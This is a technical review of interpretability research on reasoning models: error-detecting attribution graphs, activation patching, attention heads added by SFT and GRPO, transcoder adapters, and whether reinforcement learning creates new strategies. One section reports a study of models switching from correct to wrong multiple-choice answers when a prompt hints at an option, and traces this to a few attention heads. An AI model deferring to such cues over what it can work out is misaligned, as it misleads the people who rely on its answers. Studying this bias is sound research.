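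| | True/false expressions | Arithmetic expressions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Score from attribution graphs | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Best score from outputs alone | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Best score from internal activity | 53.6 | 69.4 | 56.5 |

Even the arithmetic score would make a poor error detector, because errors are rare. When set to catch 95 percent of wrong steps, the classifier also flags 37 percent of correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 of the errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. The method also takes vastly more computation than competing methods, so Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific instrument.

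The comparison somewhat favors the graphs, because most of the other methods are fixed formulas that aren't trained on labelled steps. The exceptions are probes trained on the model's average activity over a step, which scored barely above chance. On two of the three tasks, the best probe used the token embeddings, which the model's layers had not yet processed. A better probe might score much closer to the graphs.

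It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributes. Connections distinguish a circuit from a list of active parts, but when Zhao and colleagues removed the numbers about connections, the arithmetic score fell only from 92.5 to 90.9. Removing the numbers about the whole graph lowered it to 89.6, and removing those about features lowered it to 88.3.

At the last token of "14 + 7 = 21", the model is predicting what comes after 21, so the graph doesn't show how it arrived at 21. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting how the model responds to a mistake it has already written.

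Zhao and colleagues also drew the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being checked. The score fell to 86.0 for arithmetic and 68.7 for true/false expressions, but for word problems it was 70.3, as good as before. If the classifier can predict an error before the step begins, it may just be detecting that the problem is hard. Zhao and colleagues describe the later graph as better on nearly all measures, though it scored better in only five of the nine comparisons they report.

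### Poor transfer between tasks

A classifier trained on one kind of problem did badly on the others:

| Trained on | Tested on true/false expressions | Tested on arithmetic expressions | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

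Only one of the six transfers to a new task, from arithmetic to true/false expressions, beat the best output-only method. Two scored below 50, so the classifier would have done better with its answers reversed. Training on all three tasks mostly fixed the poor transfer, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it is trained on examples of each.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different tasks have different computational patterns. This may be right, but the classifier could fail to transfer even if the patterns were the same. Suppose wrong steps have about 20 percent more active features than correct ones in every task. If word problems also activate more features overall than expressions like "True and False", a cutoff learned on expressions would flag nearly every word-problem step as wrong. Measuring each statistic relative to its task's average would show whether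 this explains the poor transfer.

These error patterns are a weak basis for comparing models. They barely carry over from arithmetic expressions to word problems within one model, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether they carry over to larger models or other architectures.

### Correcting a step with one feature

The classifier can also point to particular features, which researchers can then change. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, mainly because of unusually high activity in a late layer. Zhao and colleagues traced this to one feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they held that feature at zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

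Strengthening a multiplication feature corrected another error. For −(5 + 4 × 9), the model had reached 41 and then written −1 − 41 = −42. With the feature strengthened, it wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

These interventions show that the features affect what the model writes, but they may not explain the mistakes. A feature in the last layer has no later layers to act through, so within that forward pass it can only raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. Holding it at zero may just have made the word "Multiply" less likely, and with only one addition and one multiplication left, the alternative was the right step. Lowering the score of "Multiply" directly would test this. If that corrected the mistake equally well, the feature would show where the model produced the wrong choice, but not why it got the order wrong. Two examples are also too few to tell how often such a correction succeeds.

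### Chain-of-thought features in two sizes of Pythia

Zhao and colleagues studied one size of model, while Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on GSM8K problems. They gave each model the same question twice, once after three worked examples and once by itself. They then copied features from the run with examples into the run without them and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

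They found the features with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to express a model's activity at one point as a sum of a few features. They patched only layer 2 at the last token, usually replacing the 20 features that differed most between the runs.

In Pythia-2.8B, the right answer became more likely on most problems. With the larger of two dictionaries, patching just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, making it about 25 times as likely. That could still be a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000, so it doesn't mean the model now solves the problem. In Pythia-70M, the effect varied widely from problem to problem, and the average effect was often negative.

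This is relevant to scale because the two models belong to one family and were trained on the same text, but one is 40 times the size of the other. If only larger models form internal states that help in this way, some of the mechanisms behind written reasoning may not exist in small models, in which case researchers could not find them by studying GPT-2 small.

But two models can't establish a trend. The effect might grow steadily with size or appear suddenly at some size, or Pythia-70M might be an exception. The last possibility is realistic, since Tigges and colleagues found that the 70-million-parameter model was the only one in the family that did clearly worse on their simple tasks. Layer 2 is also a third of the way through the smaller model's 6 layers but only a sixteenth of the way through the larger one's 32, so the patches came at different stages of the computation. Repeating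 the experiment on the Pythia models between these sizes, at matching depths, would help separate these explanations.

It is also unclear what the patch transferred. In Pythia-2.8B, randomly chosen features often helped more than the top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. It could also mean that almost any shift towards the activations from the run with examples helps. The comparison prompt had no examples, so the benefit may come from seeing solved problems rather than from the steps in them. A prompt with three examples that gave only the answers would have been a fairer comparison.

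### Patching from a text that keeps growing

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, 32 short word problems from the SVAMP collection. The prompts in both conditions began with a solved problem, which showed its steps in one condition and gave only the answer in the other.

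The two resulting texts differ greatly in length. Dura and colleagues align them by making both lead up to the phrase "The answer is". The position after this phrase exists in both runs, and all the patches go there:

1. Let the model write its steps, and store the output of every attention head at every written token.
2. Run the prompt without steps, and replace one head's output at the answer position with its output at one written token. Repeat this for every head and every written token.
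3. Average the effects over words of the same type, such as nouns, verbs or numbers, because the effects of single tokens are noisy.
4. Pick the three most effective heads for each word type and patch them all together.

Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching about 12 heads together did. The table shows the average distance between the patched run's predictions and those of the run with steps, where 0 means identical predictions. Without a patch, the distance is 0.387. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closed, measured by the difference between the right answer's logit and that of the closest competing answer.

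| Source of the patched activity | Distance from the run with steps | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for the same problem | 0.242 | 17.8% |
| Steps for a different problem | 0.259 | 9.6% |
| Random values | 0.402 | −0.3% |

Steps written for a different problem moved the predictions almost as much as steps for the right one. Much of what these heads carry is therefore not specific to the problem's numbers. It might be as general as a signal that the calculation is finished and a number should follow.

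The heads are mostly in the middle and later layers. Between 70 and 76 percent of the selections fell in layers 8 to 15 of the model's 24, and fewer than 5 percent in the first eight. Head 10 of layer 14 was selected most often, in 21 to 26 of the 32 problems depending on the version of the experiment.

### Heads that do several jobs

Dura and colleagues then set the selected heads to zero and counted how many of the 32 problems the model still got right. They also tested bare equations such as "28.0 − 15.0 =".

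| Heads set to zero | With written steps | Answer only | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Heads selected by patching from written steps | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Heads selected by patching random values | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Heads selected at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

On bare equations, the model fell from 11 correct answers to 3, which suggests that the heads serve more than step-by-step reasoning. Its mistakes also varied. In one problem about floor tiles, it repeated the same multiplication and never reached "The answer is". In another, it assigned a carpenter the 24 items from the worked example. Given only the equation 28 − 15, it answered 28.

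Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads support several overlapping functions, including keeping the solution on course, separating the example from the question, and producing numbers. They reject the idea of a circuit used only for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues' deduction heads may not be used only for reasoning either, because knocking them out also damaged copying.

The third row of the table weakens the evidence somewhat. The heads in that row responded most favourably to random values, which contain no information about reasoning, yet removing them left only 4 correct answers with written steps. Part of the damage may come from disabling heads to which the model is generally sensitive. Dura and colleagues also didn't trace connections between the heads or test whether the heads are enough when the rest of the model is ablated, so they haven't found a circuit in the strict sense.

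The method would be slow on longer texts. Testing every head for one written token took about 30 seconds. At that rate, testing an average solution from Bogdan and colleagues' collection would take 35 hours, even with a model this small.

### How one step shapes the next

Treating each written step separately turns a long text into many short problems with checkable answers. This shows where the first error occurs and gives enough examples for statistics. Zhao and colleagues had about 290,000 steps, compared with the three short calculations that Lindsey and colleagues examined in Haiku.

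The drawback is that no edges connect the graph for one step to the graph for another. In the solution that went from 7 × 14 = 98 to 98 + 7 = 105, a graph for the second step can trace influences back to the written "98", but no further, because "98" is now part of the input. Finding out why the model wrote 98 requires an earlier graph. Since the attention is fixed, the graph for the second step also can't explain why the model used 98 rather than going back to the original expression.

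Zhao and colleagues discard everything after the first error, which removes the steps where such an influence would matter most. A model may build on its mistake, ignore it, or detect it and start again, and their data contain none of these continuations. Dura and colleagues keep the whole text, but they patch from each written token straight to the answer, so they could easily miss an early step that matters only because it changed a later one. Measuring that influence requires changing a step and letting the model continue from there.

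## Attention heads before and after reasoning training in Qwen models

Reasoning training doesn't change a model's layout, so researchers can compare the same attention head before and after training. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) did this with Qwen models in *Thinking Sparks!*. They concluded that training for complex reasoning produces new, specialised attention heads, and that different kinds of training produce them in different ways. The circuits they found contain different heads after training, but their ablations give little evidence that these heads do the reasoning.

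### Which heads enter the circuit

The main baseline was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on mathematics. Park and colleagues compared it with a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on chains of thought from its larger model, R1. They also trained the baseline in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate written solutions. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem several times, and training made the attempts with correct answers more likely relative to the others.

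A circuit was extracted from each model with EAP-IG, using problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A head counted as new if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

| Model | Heads |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 56 in the circuit |
| Distilled by DeepSeek | 32 new |
| SFT | 34 new |
| GRPO on competition-style problems | 19 new |
| GRPO on grade-school problems | 20 new |

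After distillation, the circuit still included all of the baseline's MLPs and about two thirds of its heads. That makes about 37 old heads and 32 new ones, so nearly half the heads were new.

Park and colleagues also extracted circuits after every 100 steps of their own training runs. Under SFT, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuits, and the number of new heads rose and fell roughly with the model's reward. Park and colleagues describe this as a search in which training adds a head and keeps it if the reward improves.

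But GRPO adjusts many weights slightly at once rather than testing individual heads and keeping or discarding them. A head whose score is near the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit when very little has changed. Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions from a single model can give different circuits, and Park and colleagues don't report how much this variation alone would change the set of heads.

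GRPO may also have produced fewer new heads than SFT because of its lower learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The rate was 40 times higher for SFT than for the main GRPO run. The paper also repeats GRPO at half the SFT rate, but shows the result only as a plot. GRPO does not always produce a small set of new heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, it produced many more after step 500, spread over the early and middle layers.

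Counting heads also treats a slight change near the cutoff like a large one. Park and colleagues therefore computed a graded measure as well. If $I$ is a head's share of the total importance of all heads in the circuits, its change is

$$E = \frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}}}$$

A head whose share rises from 1 to 3 percent has a change of 0.5. The heads with large changes were broadly the ones that appeared often in the circuits. But this measure can also exaggerate, since a head whose share rises from 0 to 0.01 percent has a change of almost 1.

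### What happens without the new heads

To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues zeroed roughly five to ten of them in the distilled models. For comparison, they also zeroed heads found only in the baseline's circuit and heads from a circuit for trivia questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME.

| Distilled model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
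|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Baseline-only heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Baseline-only heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | Trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

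Park and colleagues cite the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 on AIME 2024 as evidence that the new heads matter. AIME has 30 problems a year, so this is a difference of one problem, and a score of 30 percent has a standard error of about 8 points. The drop of three problems on AIME 2025 is more suggestive, but on GPQA and AMC, removing the baseline-only heads lowered the 1.5B model's scores more than removing the new heads did.

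The 7B model solved the equivalent of 16 AIME 2024 problems without the new heads and 12 with them. All three ablations raised the score by at least 10 percentage points, so the choice of heads probably mattered little, and the intact model may just have scored low by chance. Park and colleagues instead suggest that some new heads may confuse the model.

The 1.5B model may have scored zero without its trivia heads simply because setting heads to zero can break a model. In a pilot test, Park and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with averages instead. Ablating five new heads this way lowered the 1.5B model's AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five baseline heads. They chose zeroing partly because averaging did not separate the two groups. That choice is hard to defend if the question is whether the groups differ, because the gentler test had suggested that they don't.

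Removing the SFT heads had the largest effect. The score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3 to 0, and the score on MATH, another set of competition problems, fell from 56.0 to 0.1. However, the published table lists this result under the baseline model, and the scores before removal are the baseline's usual ones. If these heads became active only through SFT, removing them should have barely affected the baseline.

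This could happen because EAP-IG favours heads whose activity differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. A head that does the same essential work on both prompts gets a score near zero and stays out of the circuit. If its activity differs between the prompts after training, it can enter the circuit even if the model depended on it all along.

Park and colleagues also strengthened and weakened heads in the baseline without removing them. They chose the heads that GRPO had added to the circuit after 100 steps on grade-school problems. Multiplying the activity of these heads by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56.0 to 60.2 and lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3. Halving their activity instead had similar effects, with scores of 63.0 on MATH and 3.3 on AIME. The two changes should have had opposite effects if these heads supplied a skill that helps with one test and hinders the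 other.

### Different openings, different circuits

Another problem is that Park and colleagues put the opening of each model's own answer in its clean prompt and the opening of the other model's answer in its corrupted prompt. The baseline's openings were phrases such as "To determine the molecular", and the reasoning model's were phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem".

These openings differ mainly in tone. A head that keeps the text informal would score highly in the reasoning model even if it contributed nothing to the mathematics. The swap also gave the two models different clean text, so their circuits could differ even if their weights were identical. Changing a number in the problem while keeping the opening the same would come closer to isolating the mathematics.

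The extracted circuit depends on the text as well as the model's weights. A second circuit from the distilled 7B model, extracted using an answer without the explicit marker that opens the model's thinking, was visibly more complex than the first, although the weights were the same.

Park and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3-8B, whose users can switch its thinking mode on and off. It scored 80.0 on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 30.0 with it off, but they found no heads that were active only with thinking on. The circuit with thinking off had more heads, and zeroing some of the extra ones raised the AIME score from 30.0 to 36.6 but lowered the AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4. A 50-point gain without dedicated heads fits the view that much of the benefit of reasoning comes from the text the model writes and then reads, but doesn't establish it, since the circuits cover only the opening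 words.

### How much of the old circuit survives

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked instead how much of the original circuit each kind of training preserves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, first with SFT and then with a variant of GRPO. The comparison is relevant to the same training methods, although the result is not a reasoning model in the usual sense.

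They found circuits by learning a mask over the attention heads. For each head, the mask value $m_h$ is a number from 0 to 1 that mixes its activity on two prompts:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{changed}}$$

The changed prompt might have a different molecule or list the answers in a different order. Training the mask makes the changed prompt's answer more likely, penalises every head that takes part, and gradually pushes the mask's values to 0 or 1. The heads left at 1 form the circuit.

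The original circuit had 297 heads, or 51.6 percent of all the heads in the model. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52 percent of the original circuit's heads. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 heads and included 68 percent. The gap was similar after two passes through the data in the runs that did best on the new task, where the circuit included 59.0 percent of the original heads after SFT and 72.5 percent after reinforcement learning.

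These percentages are less impressive than they look, because circuits this large overlap substantially by chance. A random selection of 265 heads would include about 46 percent of the original circuit, and a random selection of 296 would include about 51 percent. SFT preserved only slightly more of the circuit than chance, and reinforcement learning preserved about 17 points more than chance. Both results should also be compared with the overlap between two separate extractions from the original model. If a second extraction recovered only 70 percent of the first circuit, the reinforcement-learning result would be nearly what an unchanged model would give, and much of the apparent damage from SFT would be noise.

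Rojas Nunez and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the study doesn't compare the two methods from the same starting point. If SFT really removed half of the circuit, reinforcement learning must have restored some of it. They suggest that such recovery is possible because the share of the circuit preserved rose between the first and second pass through the data. That share would also rise if the mask selected somewhat different heads each time.

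The study does show that output changes can be a poor guide to changes inside a model. The model trained with reinforcement learning gave output probabilities further from the original model's than the SFT model did, yet it kept more of the circuit and forgot less of what the original could do. Like Park and colleagues' counts, this gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning disturbs circuits less than SFT does.

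### A circuit that training turns up

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide better evidence about what training does to a circuit, because they swapped parts of the computation between models. They studied why a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong option when the prompt includes a cue such as "I think the answer is B." They also tested three other cues: an invented earlier reply in which the model had picked the wrong option, a fact about that option that was irrelevant to the question, and the same question shown beforehand with the wrong answer marked as correct.

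In Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the activity of eight heads at the last token with their activity from the prompt without the cue reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches caused by all four kinds of cue together. Doing the same with random groups of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent. Some of the important heads attend to the letter of the suggested option, and others mostly attend elsewhere but strongly affect the answer.

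Pretrained models already follow cues when they read questions as plain text. Most of them can barely answer the questions in the chat format that assistants use, so they have few correct answers to abandon, which makes it look as if assistant training created the tendency to follow cues. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue. The model then followed cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads that mattered in Meta's chat version of Llama accounted for 54 to 73 percent of the 200-example model's switches to the cued answer.

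Copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a trained model barely changed how often the model followed cues, so training had not put the behaviour into those weights. However, a copied head still receives its input from the trained model's other layers, so the difference could be in that input.

Reinforcement learning was the last stage in the two public training pipelines studied, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a cue raised the probability of the wrong option more after this stage than just before it. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, where reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter model.

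To find out where this growth came from, they ran one model with the attention patterns that the other produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers. If $S$ is the effect of a cue, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{after swap}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other model}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose a cue raises the probability of the wrong option by 30 points before reinforcement learning and by 40 points after it. If the earlier model reaches 37 points with the later model's attention, $M$ is 0.7. The experiment used suggested answers as cues, and $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both directions for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

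In Tulu, some random groups of layers used as controls moved the difference just as far, and the swap failed a rule that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance. These groups all included layer 17, which holds the main head that passes the cue on to the answer. Gupta and colleagues then tested 20 new random groups per pipeline that avoided the layers of the relevant heads, and each moved less than 0.3 of the difference. The new test is reasonable, but they designed it after seeing the first result.

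This finding fits that of *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, where training also strengthened an existing circuit, but it concerns a bias in choosing a letter rather than a way of solving problems. The circuit matters less when the model has written something useful first. When the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model reasoned before answering, the share of correct arithmetic answers it abandoned because of a cue fell from 84 to 10 percent. On knowledge questions, which the model can't work out from the prompt, the share fell only from 92 to 64 percent.

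### Whether reinforcement learning creates strategies

These studies feed into a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new strategies or makes it more likely to use strategies it already has. Most of the evidence comes from sampling many answers. If a model produces $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct is

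$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that base models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when given enough attempts, which suggests that the base models could already solve the problems. More attempts can make a large difference: a model that is right in 2 of 64 attempts solves a problem 3 percent of the time with one attempt and 44 percent with 16.

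Evidence from inside models also favours selection. MATS, a research training programme, describes a project that steered base models by changing their internal activity while they wrote. This closed up to 91 percent of the gap to reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, without changing any weights and with interventions on only 12 percent of tokens. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) followed circuits through the whole training of OLMo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on the first attempt but not within 32 attempts, and it shifted the whole model slightly without reorganising individual circuits. That pattern is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' account of a targeted search for new heads.

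The best experiments on the dispute control what the model knows beforehand. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a form of arithmetic in which invented symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. Working forwards or backwards can solve either kind, but working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second.

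They used SFT to teach one or both strategies on problems with two to five steps, then applied GRPO. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategies taught | Before GRPO | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Before GRPO, the model taught both strategies chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of training, it learned to choose the one that suited each problem. The other two models improved only on problems that suited the strategy they had been taught, if at all, and neither discovered the other strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried problems that chained several smaller problems together. GRPO helped only if SFT had included some short chains, even though the model could already solve the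 separate parts.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached the opposite conclusion with a puzzle in which a model applies rules to shorten a string of letters. For example, if the rules replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The researchers pretrained a small transformer on single steps only, then gave it problems too long to solve one step at a time within the space allowed.

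On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. During training, it began to combine steps, writing "a" for "bae" directly, and by the end it mostly reused combinations it had found earlier. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could check that these shortcuts were valid. This check provides stronger evidence than a rise in correct answers, because the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

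They compared GRPO with a simpler method that collects the model's successful attempts and trains it to imitate them. The simpler method also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid. The difference follows from how GRPO uses failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and some kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out some technical terms, GRPO changes the likelihood of that step in proportion to

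$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. GRPO discourages the step because it is less common in successes than in failures (0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25), whereas imitating the successes would encourage it.

To see whether this holds in an ordinary language model, they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits with disguised symbols. SFT taught it to remove one element at a time. They tested it on four levels of problems too long for that method, with 40 problems per level. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. Every success used at least one valid shortcut. The trained model also applied a shortcut that training had neither shown nor required, reducing "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)"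 to X in 7 of 9 test cases.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, one that rotates the string and one that adds 3 to its first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly but solved no held-out problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts. GRPO then did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised the Gemma model's first-attempt accuracy from 0 to 48 percent. Qu later found that, before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems within 64 attempts each, which was enough for learning to start.

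Adding 100 examples of combined operations changed the result for the Qwen models. With these examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18 percent of the held-out problems within 64 attempts before GRPO and 48 percent after it, so GRPO did more than make the first attempt more reliable.

GRPO can thus reinforce correct solutions only if the model sometimes produces them. Abdulsalam and colleagues included easier problems in training. Their pretrained model could solve some of these, which helped it learn to solve the harder ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models may never have solved a chained problem when SFT included no chains. On this reading, reinforcement learning can assemble a strategy that the model practically never used in full, but only if the model has the parts of that strategy and occasionally earns a reward during training.

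### What circuits could add to the dispute

Sampling can't distinguish a strategy a model lacks from one it uses once in a million attempts. Circuit analysis could help, because the components for a strategy may be present and working even if the model never uses it.

Qwen3-4B's unexpected shortcut is a good test of whether GRPO taught the model a new operation or connected the disguised symbols to knowledge it already had. Its pretraining data almost certainly included the rules of logic in ordinary notation. Researchers could find the circuit that the original model uses for the same simplification in ordinary notation, then patch it in the trained model while it works with the disguised symbols. If patching the circuit changed the answer as it does in ordinary notation, and patching random components did not, the trained model would be reusing the original model's circuit. De Varda and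 colleagues used a similar approach to compare arithmetic in digits and in words.

A circuit experiment could also test the selection account. If GRPO only changed which strategy Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model uses, that choice should depend on the model's computation just before the first line of the solution. Giving the SFT model the GRPO-trained model's attention patterns at that point, as Gupta and colleagues did for cues, should make it use the suitable strategy. The model's circuit for a single operation should be nearly the same before and after GRPO.

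Even with a clear result, people could disagree about what counts as "new". In the string puzzle, a model that writes "a" for "bae" could be running its two old circuits one after the other within a single forward pass, or it could have memorised the pair as one rule. The output is the same either way, but patching the intermediate result, the "c" that the model no longer writes down, would show whether the model still computes it.

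## Why a distilled reasoning model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" just after they reach an answer, then go back over their work. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) traced what produces the word in one distilled model and found little sign that the model had noticed a possible mistake, though it looks that way to a reader. The features that training added seem to produce "Wait" without responding to the answer before it.

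Where Park and colleagues compared attention heads before and after reasoning training, Hu and colleagues compared MLPs.

### Learning only what training changed

An ordinary transcoder learns to reproduce everything an MLP does, and most of that has nothing to do with reasoning training. A transcoder adapter keeps the base model's MLP as it is and learns only the difference between it and the reasoning model's MLP. At layer $l$,

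$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{\,l}_{\text{reasoning}}(h_{l-1}), \qquad h_l = h'_l + \text{MLP}^{\,l}_{\text{base}}(h'_l) + T^{\,l}(h'_l)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream and $T$ is the adapter, a transcoder for that layer. The attention comes from the reasoning model.

Hu and colleagues trained adapters for two pairs of models. One pair is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples from R1. The other is Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. The training text was 50,000 solutions written by QwQ-32B. Only the adapter's weights could change, and training tried to make four things small:

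- the difference between the two models' next-token predictions
- the error in the residual stream after each layer
- the change in the prediction when one model runs up to some layer and the other finishes the computation
- the total activity of the features, so that most stay at zero

Without the third term, the residual stream still matched well, but the predictions were worse when layers from the two models ran together.

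The difference was much easier to learn than a whole MLP. The adapters for the 7B pair averaged between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
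| With the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| With the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| With retrained MLPs instead of an adapter | 8.5% |

Even the base model matches the reasoning model on about three in five tokens, because much of any solution is predictable. The last row is roughly the best result one could expect, since R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on R1's text and the adapters on QwQ's.

The models with adapters can also write coherent solutions thousands of tokens long, so researchers can remove a group of features and let the model solve the whole problem again. This is an advantage over the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which researchers tested mainly on the next few words. The 32B adapters nearly matched QwQ's accuracy. The 7B adapters fell short by about as much as the retrained MLPs did. In the first version of the paper, Hu and colleagues wrote that the adapters typically recovered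 50 to 90 percent of the gain from reasoning training.

### New attention with the old MLPs

The hybrid in the second row of the table has all the reasoning model's attention and embeddings, but the base model's MLPs. It wrote short answers and did badly, even after Hu and colleagues gave it worked examples or retuned the steps that rescale its vectors. So, at least in this model, new attention heads aren't enough to produce reasoning, and a list of newly active heads, such as Park and colleagues', can't be a full account of reasoning training.

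Another result in the same paper complicates the comparison. Hu and colleagues found 811 adapter features that are active only on the formatting of the prompt, such as the markers that open the assistant's turn. They call these template features. The table gives averages over four tests: AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Accuracy | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
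| Hybrid | 29.4% | 1,237 |
| Hybrid with template features | 46.5% | 1,504 |
| Hybrid with the full adapter | 55.2% | 7,216 |

The template features alone closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap while adding fewer than 300 tokens. Nearly a third of the plain hybrid's responses broke down into repetition, compared with 8 percent for the full adapter. Much of the hybrid's low accuracy may therefore come from a mismatch between new attention and old MLPs, which a few features can repair. The difference in length is better evidence than the difference in accuracy, because the hybrid still writes short answers after the repair.

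The experiment also doesn't show whether the attention changes are necessary. Testing that would require the opposite hybrid, with the base model's attention and the reasoning model's MLPs, which Hu and colleagues don't report. Long reasoning may need both the attention and the MLP changes.

### What the added features respond to

Every adapter feature corresponds to some change from training, so sorting the features gives a rough picture of what changed. Hu and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini to sort the features of the 7B adapter with an average of 1.4 active features per token. The model sorted each feature using the passages where it was most active and the tokens it promoted.

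About 48 percent of the features looked like those in any language model, responding to punctuation or promoting common words. Another 37 percent concerned mathematics, science or code. Only 9 percent concerned behavior typical of reasoning models. Some of these promoted "Wait", and others responded to particular phrases or to a stage of the reasoning, such as revisiting an assumption. The rest had no clear pattern.

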